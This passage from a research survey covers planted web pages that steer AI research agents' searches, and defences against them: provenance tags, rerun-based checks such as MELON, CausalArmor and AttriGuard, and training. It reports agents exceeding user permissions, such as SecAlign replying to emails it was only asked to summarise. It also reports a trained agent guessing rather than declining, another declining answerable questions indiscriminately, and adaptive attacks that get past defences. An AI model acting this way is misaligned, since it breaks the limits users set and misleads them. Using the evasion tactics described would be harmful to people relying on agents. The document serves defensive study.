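The rule also depends heavily on how a term is written. It would miss "blizyester", the invented substance in Davidson and colleagues' product labels, because the word is neither an acronym nor a capitalised phrase. But it would tag a search for Linda Lingle if only one website had mentioned her, and the agent might then be less likely to use the page that answers the question. Shopping comparisons seldom involve finding a name on one page and then searching for it, so the 3.8% rate of false tags probably underestimates the rate for research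 that depends on names.

### Signs of independence that are harder to fake

Luo and colleagues suggest checking the links between publishers, the history of each page and the date a term first appeared, as well as the number of websites. They haven't tested these signs, and each has a drawback.

Checking who owns each site would reveal when the same company runs two buying guides. An agent could compare domain registration records, which Mochizuki and colleagues also used to identify publishers. They had two models classify each site and settled disagreements by hand, which is too slow for an agent reading hundreds of pages. Registration services often hide the owner's name, and a careful attacker can own the sites through different companies. The check could also wrongly treat two newspapers with the same owner as one source, even if their reporters had investigated separately.

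A page's history could show that someone added a restaurant recommendation last week to a thread from five years ago. Wikipedia publishes its edits and forums usually date their comments, but most other sites don't, so the agent would have to find an archived copy, which takes at least one more request per page. A recent edit may also be an honest correction, and false content can go unnoticed for years. Zhang and colleagues describe hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that one editor added to Chinese Wikipedia, which went undetected for more than a decade.

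Checking when a metric first appeared is probably the best way to detect a coined one. If every early mention of TLSI dates from the same month, the agent has good reason to doubt that reviewers have been overlooking it for years. This check requires a dated index of the web, which a search company is much more likely to have than the developer of a small agent. But the check would also cast doubt on a newly discovered battery fault, where a delay could hurt someone. The agent should still report a safety warning and say that it has only one source, even if the warning doesn't change the ranking.

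Together, these checks would force an attacker to run several websites that appear to have different owners and to publish the term well before needing it. That might not be worth the trouble for someone selling a single cheap gadget, but a large company could afford it.

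## Can an agent test whether a search depends on a single page?

Provenance tagging marks a search for a name that only one website has mentioned. But the agent might have searched for that name anyway, because the model already knew it. A query-independence check tests whether the agent would still have made the search if it hadn't read a particular page, or anything from a particular publisher.

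For a root question x, a history H, a page d and a follow-up query q, the quantity of interest is

dependence = P(q | x, H) − P(q | x, H without d),

where q stands for any wording of the same search. If the agent makes the search 90% of the time with the page and 85% of the time without it, the page hardly matters. If the second figure is 5%, the search depends on the page.

### Four ways to check

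In the ash-tree example, the agent's third query was "emerald ash borer emamectin benzoate injection cost". The most direct check is to delete the page that recommended the insecticide, have the agent write its third query again, and see whether it still searches for emamectin benzoate. Deleting every page from the same site also covers the case where a publisher repeats the recommendation on several pages.

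The software also has to delete the page's traces from the agent's notes and reasoning, or the agent may copy the lead from there. It should run the check the first time a lead appears in a query, because by the next round the lead is in the agent's own search history, and deleting the original page may change nothing.

A second method is to keep the pages and hide the user's request. If the model still makes the same search, the pages alone were enough to produce it. Deleting a page tests whether it was necessary for a search, while hiding the request tests whether it was sufficient. The bait page about Vraxxen Plimorio, which contained an instruction to look up a quote, would probably be both. The page about emamectin benzoate is necessary but not sufficient, because without the user's request the model would have no reason to look up the insecticide's price. The same is true of the buying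 guide that introduced the invented stability index (TLSI), so neither test can distinguish agenda seeding from a bridge document.

The third method is to have a second planner that hasn't read the page choose the next search. This needs only one model call, however many pages the agent has read. But two planners may choose different searches for many reasons, so a different choice is weak evidence that the search depends on any one page.

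The easiest method is to trace each new word in the query to the first page that contained it, which requires only a text search. Ning and colleagues traced words this way, but a match can't establish that the page caused the query. Tracing is nearly conclusive for an invented name like TLSI, because the name couldn't have come from the model's training. A rerun is more useful for a name like "emerald ash borer", which could have come from either the page or the training.

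| Check | Detects | Misses | Model calls per follow-up query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a page or site | Searches that need it | Leads that another site also supplies | One per page or site |
| Mask the request | Pages that order a search | Pages that only give a reason to search | One |
| Ask a second planner | Searches it wouldn't choose without the page | Planted leads it would also think of | One |
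| Trace the words | Where a new term first appeared | Paraphrases, and whether the page caused the search | None |

### Tests built for emails and payments

Researchers have developed several such tests to stop prompt injection in agents that send emails or move money. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. This second run receives everything the agent's tools have returned, with a neutral request to summarise it and carry out any instructions it contains. If the original run proposes an action very similar to one from the masked run, the system stops it.

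With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo tasks, MELON lowered the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the cost of model calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. It raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms flagged real risks, because in each case the user had told the agent to follow unverified instructions from an outside source.

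In 73% of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, the harm was in the agent's written response rather than in an action. That is a serious gap for a research agent, whose main product is a written report.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, used deletion. For a proposed action Y and context C, they measure the influence of each component X, which may be the user's request or one tool result, as

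Δ(X) = [log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)] / length of Y.

If a tool result has more influence than the user's request, another model removes any instructions from it, and the agent chooses again. The system also blanks out the agent's reasoning after the suspicious result. Without that step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, which supports the point about deleting a page's traces.

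With Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor lowered the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 32.47% to 0.62% without reducing the number of tasks completed. But it checks only actions that could do direct harm, such as sending or writing. Searching and reading are exempt by default, so these results don't show how well it would work on search queries.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites what the agent has read to weaken any commands in it, rather than deleting the page or hiding the request. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. The method then asks the agent for its next action again, keeping its earlier actions fixed. The original action goes ahead if the second run proposes the same action or one that a judging model considers close enough.

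None of the standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. In a further test by He and colleagues, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded against AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5 and 9.8% with Llama 3.3. Against MELON, which had also stopped every standard attack in this sample, it succeeded in 82% of cases with Gemini.

All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had more detailed information. Visiting it looked like a reasonable step in the user's task, so the agent proposed it even after the rewriting. This is an edge case for an agent that sends emails, but a research agent follows up on hints like that all the time. AttriGuard would probably also let through a search for TLSI, because a weaker version of the guide would still contain the claim that the index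 matters.

*AgentSentry* (2026) describes another test of this kind, which tracks its scores over a short window of steps instead of judging each action separately. That might suit a series of searches better.

No one appears to have tested whether these reruns can detect a planted page's influence on search queries. The closest study, by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, deleted paragraphs and compared the next queries, but it measured usefulness and had no attacker.

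### The cost for ten searches

Suppose an agent makes ten searches and reads ten pages after each. It has read ten pages before its second query, twenty before its third, and ninety before its tenth. Checking each of the nine follow-up queries against every page read so far takes

10 + 20 + … + 90 = 450 reruns.

If each search's ten pages come from five new sites, with two pages per site, checking by site takes 225 reruns. Each rerun also processes nearly all the retrieved pages again. If the agent rereads everything before each query and once more for the report, an ordinary run processes 550 pages in total. The page-by-page check adds 28,050 pages, about 51 times the original reading, and the site-by-site check adds 13,800, about 25 times. Masking the request adds only nine reruns and 450 pages, which is consistent with MELON's doubling of costs.

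Checking only the latest results reduces the number of reruns to 90 if pages are deleted one at a time, or 45 if sites are, but it misses leads from earlier rounds. It may be better to first find which sites contain the new words in each query, then delete only those sites. With two such sites per query, that takes 18 reruns.

Kim and colleagues save time by having a smaller model score the proposed action under all the versions of the context in one batch, instead of asking the agent to write a new action for each. In AgentDojo runs without attacks, their whole system took 22% to 30% longer than an undefended agent. Computation still grows with the number of sources, and a research agent reads far more of them. A small model may also have learned fewer facts than the agent, so its scores could indicate that a query depended on a page when the agent could have supplied the name without it.

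### Reruns that differ by chance

Models don't repeat themselves exactly, so a search can disappear from a rerun for reasons unrelated to the deleted page. Suppose the agent makes a certain search 80% of the time, whichever single page is missing. If the software deletes each of ten pages once, the chance that the search disappears at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A search that depends on none of the pages will therefore usually appear to depend on at least one. Rerunning five times per page and taking the majority result lowers the chance of this error only to about 45%, and takes five times as much compute. The software also needs reruns with nothing deleted, to measure how often the search disappears by chance.

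Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next token, does not guarantee that repeated runs will match. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of a coding agent and found that they typically diverged at the fifth token at the default setting and at the 56th at temperature 0. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes such differences to how hosted services process many requests together. He found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated itself exactly.

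Restarting a run from a saved state may not reproduce the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated task and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved state had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it fixed the problem. Agreement between reruns therefore doesn't show that they reproduce the original, so researchers also have to compare an unedited rerun with it.

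*DR Tulu* (2025) reports that the same search query can return noticeably different results within a short interval. An independence check can avoid this source of variation by reusing the saved results and stopping once the agent writes its next query.

Comparing whole runs would be much less informative. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) gave one commercial product the same prompt ten times. A typical pair of reports shared only about 12% of the entities named in either report and about 1% of the pages cited in either. On shorter tasks, agents vary less in which tools they use. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found only 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool calls per ten runs. But two runs can use the same tools in the same order and still search for different things.

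### Most dependent searches are harmless

A more basic problem, even for a perfect test of dependence, is that many good searches depend on one page. The search "Linda Lingle political party" may depend entirely on the page that named her, and the page was useful because it supplied her name.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured this problem for actions other than searches. In their example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and either supplies her account number or leaves the agent to look it up with a banking tool. The payment is the same and the user has authorised it either way. But in the researchers' reconstruction of CausalArmor's score from the published method, the payment seemed more like an attack when the agent looked up the number.

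They built 24 such cases, and the score moved towards "attack" in all of them with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. A threshold set so that it never flagged a legitimate action missed 75% of the unauthorised ones with one model and 62.5% with the other.

The problem is probably worse for searches. When a user asks to pay Alice, software can at least check that the money is going to her. A user who asks what is killing their ash trees hasn't specified which searches are acceptable, and can't be expected to.

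A calculation with invented but plausible rates shows how many false alarms this could cause. Suppose planted pages cause 1% of follow-up queries, the check flags 90% of those, and 30% of honest follow-up queries also depend on one page. Out of 10,000 queries, the check flags 90 of the 100 that planted pages caused and 2,970 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of flags that reveal an attack is

90 / (90 + 2,970) ≈ 2.9%,

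which means 33 false alarms for every real one. The result depends heavily on both rates:

| Queries caused by planted pages | 30% of honest queries depend on one page | 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% of flags are attacks | 15.4% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 66.7% |

Nobody has measured the share of honest queries that depend on one page, but it is likely to be high for questions that require finding one name after another. The check would therefore raise the most false alarms where leads are most useful. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted 35.7% of paragraphs as bridge documents, but that figure is doubtful and doesn't measure this share.

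### When several sites supply the same lead

Deleting one site at a time fails to reveal influence when two sites supply the same lead. Suppose an attacker's buying guide and technical explainer both mention TLSI, and either would be enough to make the agent search for it. If only one is deleted, the agent still searches for TLSI because of the other. Each appears to have no influence, although the agent would not search for TLSI if both were deleted. This often happened in the agenda-seeding experiment.

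Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence thinly over several sources, though they think this is hard to do with instructions because the harmful action usually needs one decisive trigger. That may be true of a bank transfer, but two sites can easily mention the same metric, so a search for that metric may not depend on either page alone.

One solution is to divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and averages how much difference each makes. Here, only the first of the two sites to be added makes a difference, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Shah tested the method on the opposite problem, a simulated failure that required two bad steps together. It gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45 of the credit, while testing them separately overstated their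 combined effect. The method can require a lot of computation, since twenty sites have more than a million possible combinations. Shah reduces this by sampling some of the orders, but each one still takes many reruns.

Deleting every page that mentions the new term and rerunning once uses much less compute. The search for TLSI would then disappear, but so might the search for emamectin benzoate, even if five universities had independently recommended it. Deleting the group shows that the agent learned the term from its reading, but not whether the publishers are independent. For that, the agent would still need evidence about who owns the sites and when the term first appeared.

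### Letting the search go ahead

Most dependent searches are harmless, so a check that blocks them would do a lot of damage. When Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 tasks with misleading outside text, it lowered the rate of the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. But in all nine runs where it blocked a legitimate action, the agent did not achieve what the user had authorised.

A more sensible response is to allow a dependent search but limit what can follow from it. Provenance tagging does this by marking the pages that the search finds. An agent could also limit how many dependent searches it runs in a row, for example to one. This would shorten the trail of searches about Vraxxen Plimorio, although in Choi and colleagues' tests a shorter trail protected QwQ much more than Llama. The limit would also stop a legitimate search that needed two unfamiliar names in succession.

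*Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes an agent that could support such a budget. The agent proposes several search directions, explores each in a separate branch with its own limit, and then compares the evidence. One branch could follow the dependent lead while another started again from the user's question. The design isn't intended as a defence, so it's unclear how it would handle planted pages.

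The agent could also pair each dependent search with one from a planner that hasn't read the page. Alongside the search for TLSI, it might search for what engineers measure when they test portable power stations. If about three of the nine follow-up queries are dependent, this adds only about three searches. The paired search should avoid the lead's wording, or it may return the same publisher's pages. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) has a test environment that could show whether this works. The agent starts with two coordinated pages that give the same false location for an archive. It has to search to find the signed record with the right answer, but searching can also return three more copies of the false pages.

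If the lead never appears in the matching searches, that is a good reason not to rank products by TLSI, but it doesn't cast doubt on the page that named Linda Lingle.

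## How could resistance be trained and tested?

Filters, tags and reruns leave an agent's model unchanged. Training could teach the model to judge which leads to follow, and would add little computation to each search. Early research on such training deals with false answers, harmful requests and planted instructions, but no published study appears to train a research agent to resist planted pages that redirect its searches.

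### What ordinary training rewards

Most search agents learn from a score for the final answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, lets an agent search the live web, sometimes making 100 tool calls in one attempt. A language model then compares the answer with the correct one and gives a score between 0 and 1.

When most pages are honest, this scoring rewards an agent for following leads and for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. An agent that checks a second source does more work for the same score. The instructions for *Harness-1* even tell the agent to treat names that link its pieces of evidence as signals for what to search next.

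Developers have good reasons to keep training pages accurate. *SearchGym* (2026) uses a verified collection because errors in the pages can lead training to penalise correct reasoning and reward made-up answers that happen to match. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds rewards for answers that the agent's citations support, but an agent can also cite a planted page.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested how such training affects an agent's response to false pages. They used 1,114 questions that require more than one Wikipedia article, and added one, three or eight reworded copies of a false claim to 21 million genuine passages, leaving the passage with the right answer in place. The agent could make four searches and saw three passages from each, so eight copies could take up most of what it read. The table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that switched to the false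 one.

| Model and training | One copy | Three copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 40.7 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, final-answer reward | 42.7 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, final-answer reward | 35.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 37.3 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, final-answer reward | 33.8 | 61.3 | 66.7 |

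Ordinary training doesn't appear to make agents resist repeated claims. Yang and colleagues go further, concluding that reinforcement learning makes agents defer more to such claims. Their figures support this for the Qwen models with eight copies, but Llama deferred slightly less after training.

Training taught Qwen2.5-7B to guess. When the evidence for an answer was deleted, the model declined to answer 47% of the time before training, but only 3% to 14% of the time within 100 training steps. If a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero, guessing can only help the model's score.

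Search-R1 also searched less when the collection contained copies, averaging 2.49 searches on the clean collection and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false. With eight false copies, the 7B model trained on final answers switched in 34% of cases where it had found the genuine passage, compared with 82% where it hadn't. Yang and colleagues therefore think the main failure is in finding evidence, not weighing it. But the comparison isn't randomised, and the genuine passage may be easier to find on questions that are easier in other ways. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that an agent can still follow one misleading document after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

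### Training on pages that mislead

Yang and colleagues then trained agents on altered versions of the same collection. Some versions contained copies of a false claim, and others contained copies of the true claim worded the same way, so the agents couldn't learn to spot falsehoods by their style. In other versions, the researchers duplicated the genuine passage, edited it to give a different answer, or deleted it.

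The training had two stages. In the first, a larger model answered the questions with a hint that named the articles it needed. The researchers kept 3,582 successful runs. They discarded any run that searched for an article from the hint before its name had appeared in the question or an earlier result. They then removed the hint and trained the smaller model to imitate the runs, which in effect demonstrate how to follow a bridge document instead of stopping at a false answer.

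The second stage is reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, genuine passage found | 1 |
| Right answer, genuine passage not found | 0.25 |
| Declines when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Declines an answerable question | 0 |
| Any other answer | −0.1 |

The agent can earn up to 0.45 more for finding the genuine passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it answers. Let p be its chance of being right on an answerable question and g the reward for a right answer. Answering then pays better than declining if

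p × g − (1 − p) × 0.1 > 0, or p > 0.1 / (g + 0.1).

The threshold is 9% with the genuine passage and 29% without it. These thresholds may suit trivia, but an agent that recommends medicines should need much more confidence. A penalty of 1 would raise the 9% threshold to 50%.

A common training step can remove the effect of such a penalty's size. Many methods subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If three of six attempts decline and score 0, while the other three are wrong and score −λ, the average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. The adjusted scores are then +1 and −1 for any positive λ, so in that group a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 10. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent with this division, it was soon declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions, so they left the division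 out.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| | Untrained | Final-answer reward | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that switched, one copy | 41.9 | 35.2 | 14.3 |
| Correct answers that switched, eight copies | 58.8 | 67.7 | 28.9 |
| Genuine passage found, eight copies | 7.1 | 15.9 | 25.8 |
| Right answers, eight copies | 5.5 | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| Right answers, seven ordinary question sets | 28.8 | 36.5 | 34.9 |

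This much resistance seems worth losing 1.6 points of ordinary accuracy, and the training took only about two hours on four large processors. But with eight copies, the agent still answered only one question in six correctly. It also declined 27.8% of questions when the evidence was intact and 37.6% when the evidence was missing. Much of its caution was therefore indiscriminate.

The rewards did little without the demonstrations. In a run that skipped the first stage, the agent still switched away from 69.4% of its correct answers when there were eight copies. This is probably because the untrained agent hardly ever searched past the copies, so reinforcement learning had almost no good behaviour to reinforce.

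The resistance also carried over only partly to false claims written by a different model. The trained agent switched 19.0% of its correct answers when the claims came from the model that had written its training claims, but 38.8% when they came from another model. The untrained agent did about equally badly on both sets.

The rewards also count the genuine passage as correct after the researchers have edited it. This teaches the agent to rely on current evidence more than its memory, but it could make the agent more vulnerable to attacks like WARP, which edit pages that agents already read.

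*FALCA* (2026) is slightly more relevant to steering. It trains an agent on runs in which a "falsifier" challenges each candidate answer before that answer can affect later research. However, this is meant to stop the agent from building on its own weak guesses, not to help it resist planted pages.

### Scoring the queries themselves

A reward can also apply to individual queries. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeSearch*, a paper on harmful user requests that shares its name with Dong and colleagues' test of unreliable websites. They trained an agent on 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests. The agent earned rewards for correct answers to the questions and for safe, helpful responses to the requests. A language model also judged the agent's queries on the harmful requests, and the penalty for an unsafe query was 3.5 times the reward for a safe one.

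Compared with training for accuracy alone, training that included a query reward lowered the rate of harmful responses on three test sets from 32.4%, 36.3% and 87.3% to 2.2%, 0.2% and 1.9%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The same training without that reward gave rates of 8.9%, 5.8% and 3.6%. Part of the improvement came from searching less. On the first set, the agent ran searches for 21.8% of requests, compared with 72.8% after training for accuracy alone. Searching less is a reasonable response to a harmful request, but it is a poor way to resist planted pages.

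MosaicLeaks penalises queries that reveal private information, but its findings about rewards apply more generally. Gurung and colleagues found that training was unstable when they rewarded only the final outcome, probably because the credit was spread over often more than 30 model calls. So they rewarded each planning step for searching the right source and finding the document with the answer, and compared it only with similar steps. They used a small classifier, trained on 26,734 examples, for the privacy penalty because a large model would have been too expensive.

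Both projects have a judge that can recognise a bad query. Steering is harder to judge, because "TLSI portable power station test" is a sensible search only if the Transient Load Stability Index wasn't made up. A training environment can solve this because its designers know which pages they planted.

### Teaching models to ignore instructions in pages

Other training teaches models to resist prompt injection. An instruction hierarchy ranks the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a web page. The model is rewarded for following the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama, was trained on pairs of responses to text containing a planted instruction. The preferred response did the user's task, and the other obeyed the planted instruction.

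Laboratories can extend such training through automated red-teaming, in which one model invents attacks and developers train another on the ones that work. *CoDeL* (2026) trains both sides in turn. Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. It rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when only the attacker could learn. With a fixed set of attacks, the rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, after which the defender had little left to learn. *CoER* (2026) also trains the defender against earlier versions of the attacker, which could keep the defender from forgetting how to resist them.

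Like other defences against prompt injection, such training doesn't cover pages that only make claims, such as the buying guide that introduced TLSI, because they contain no instruction for the agent to ignore.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested SecAlign on emails without the usual signs of an injection. The user had asked only for a summary. One version of each email falsely claimed that somebody had authorised the assistant to reply, while the other made an ordinary request or said that an automated reply would be fine. The assistant should not have replied to either, but SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the first kind and 85.1% of the second. Llama without SecAlign training replied to 54.0% and 49.8%. The false claims raised the reply rate only slightly, so the results are better evidence that SecAlign misjudged what the user had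 allowed than that it replied because of the claims.

In another test, the researchers told both models to summarise emails and flag suspicious ones. Neither model obeyed any of the 4,300 planted instructions, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for Llama. A research agent with the same weakness might ignore instructions planted in a page without warning the user.

### Attackers who adapt

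*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Its automated attacks try a text against the defended model, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. They succeeded 96% of the time against SecAlign, up from a reported 2%, and more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Sandwich, which had held fixed attacks to a success rate as low as 1%. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants succeeded in every scenario tested.

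These figures count whether an attacker eventually finds something that works, so they aren't comparable with success rates per attempt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public competition, each of three common strategies succeeded in about 3.4% of attempts. If every attempt had that chance independently, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once with probability

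1 − 0.966⁵⁰ ≈ 82%.

Attackers can adapt persuasion too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let a model rewrite its emails up to 15 times in each of three attempts, which raised its success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.67% to 96.7%. It most often forged an earlier message from the user. When the researchers told it to use only arguments, it rarely succeeded against Claude but reached 79.0% against GPT-5.2, although it sometimes broke that rule.

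A publisher would have a harder time than these attackers, because a search engine has to index each new version of a page before an agent can find it. Weak defences can also be useful. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, but they acknowledge that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Will some attacks always work?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no agent can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose one buying guide describes a real problem with power stations and another describes an invented one, and everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases. If it acts on the guide with probability a, then

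chance of believing the false guide + chance of ignoring the true one = a + (1 − a) = 1.

Training can change a, but it can't make both errors unlikely.

The proof applies only when the two cases still look identical after every check the agent can make. The researchers say the proof doesn't establish whether such a pair always exists. A research agent has more ways to check than an email assistant because it can keep searching. A real battery fault should leave traces in recall notices and owners' complaints, and forging all of those takes an attacker time and money.

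The agent can also report the problem as unconfirmed without changing its ranking, so it doesn't have to either believe the guide or ignore it.

Even their own experiments suggest that agents can improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond its permissions when it had no earlier legitimate requests to learn from, and 7.0% when it did. The argument rules out a perfect defence for indistinguishable cases, but still allows for much better ones. The researchers suggest training on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has allowed, and similar training could work for leads.

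### A proposal for training

The design below is an untested proposal. Each training question comes with three versions of the web. For the invented power stations in the agenda-seeding experiment by Luo and colleagues, the versions might be as follows.

| Version | New lead | What further searches find | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Ordinary reviews | Wattix Grid is best |
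| Planted | A guide says reviewers overlook TLSI | Only the attacker's pages | Wattix Grid is best |
| Honest surprise | A guide says reviewers overlook a battery fault in Wattix Grid | A recall notice and independent complaints | Another product is best |

In other questions, the fault would be false and the metric real, so that the agent couldn't learn to believe every fault and reject every metric. The same model should write both kinds of guide. *DeepStress* (2026) varies how trustworthy a page looks separately from whether its claims are true, which would be useful here too. The ordinary pages should stay the same in all three versions, as they do in the tests by Bi and colleagues.

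A right conclusion would score 1, a wrong one −1, and a refusal to choose 0. The table shows how three simple habits would score if each version came up equally often and investigation always revealed the truth.

| Habit | Clean | Planted | Honest surprise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every new lead | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Believe every new lead | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Investigate, then decide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

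Without the honest surprises, an agent that ignored every lead would get a perfect score.

The agent would also earn 0.2, once per run, for a query that finds independent evidence about an honest lead. It would not be penalized for looking up a planted lead, because the two may look identical before the search, and a penalty for one would cancel the reward for the other. A penalty of, say, 0.01 for every search would discourage long trails like the one about Vraxxen Plimorio. Since rewards alone did little in EchoSpec, training should begin with demonstrations of successful investigations.

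The final test should include kinds of attack that the agent didn't see in training. For example, training might use repeated false claims, agenda seeding and simple injections, while the test uses trails of invented names, false stories spread across several pages and edited forum threads. The test should also cover new topics and use pages written by a different model. It should include new kinds of surprising but genuine content too, or the agent might just learn that recall notices are genuine and everything else is fake.

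### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Redirected queries | Share of follow-up queries that match none from a reference set of clean runs, minus the same share for a new clean run |
| Adoption | Share of runs that accept the planted claim before the final report |
| Final conclusion | Share of reports that reach the attacker's conclusion |
| Recovery | Among runs that adopted the claim, share that find independent evidence and drop it |
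| Use of honest leads | Share of honest-surprise runs that reach the right conclusion |
| Clean quality | Right conclusions and refusals when there is no new lead |
| Cost | Searches, pages and tokens per run, plus the cost of training |

The subtraction in the first row allows for ordinary variation between runs. Adoption and recovery follow the five-state scheme of Bi and colleagues. For the final conclusion, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) sensibly counts a report as a failure only if it endorses the false conclusion, so a report that discusses TLSI and rejects it wouldn't count.

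Researchers should calculate the main results over all questions. The EchoSpec figures for switched answers cover only the questions that each agent answered correctly on clean pages. That is about 198 questions for the untrained 7B model and 305 for the trained one, so the two percentages describe different sets of questions.

### A paired test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers test an agent on the same 200 questions with planted leads before and after training. The agent reaches the attacker's conclusion on 30 questions before training and on 18 after.

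| | New agent misled | New agent not misled |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent misled | 14 | 16 |
| Old agent not misled | 4 | 166 |

Only the 20 questions on which the agents differ can show which one is better. If training made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either agent, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.012,

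where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 20. This is McNemar's exact test. A standard comparison of 15% with 9% that ignored the pairing would give about 0.065, which falls short of the usual 0.05 threshold. If the researchers run each question several times, they should combine those runs into one result per question, because repeated runs aren't independent evidence.

Now suppose that, on 200 questions with honest surprises, the old agent alone is right on 20 and the new agent alone on 8. The same test gives p ≈ 0.036 in favour of the old agent. Training has prevented a net 12 errors on planted leads and caused a net 12 on honest ones. The agent may just have become more suspicious, which would have looked like a success if the test had included only planted pages.

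### Why the attacker must know the defence

A low p-value applies only to the attacks in the test. An attacker can read the published defence and design pages to get around it. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without using knowledge of how it worked. With that knowledge, they raised the rate to 95% by writing instructions that applied only outside MELON's masked run. Provenance tagging failed in a similar way once the attacker added a second buying guide on another website.

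A test shouldn't depend on the defence staying secret, though secrecy may delay attackers. Researchers should tell attackers exactly how the defence works and what kinds of attack were used in training, then allow them many attempts against the trained agent. The attackers should include both people and automated systems. On the defences where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

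Even if the attacker in the test knows the defence, it should have a limited number of pages and websites and no control over the search rankings. Most publishers don't know exactly what a user will ask, so the attacker should refine its pages using practice questions before the researchers test the pages on different questions about the same topic.
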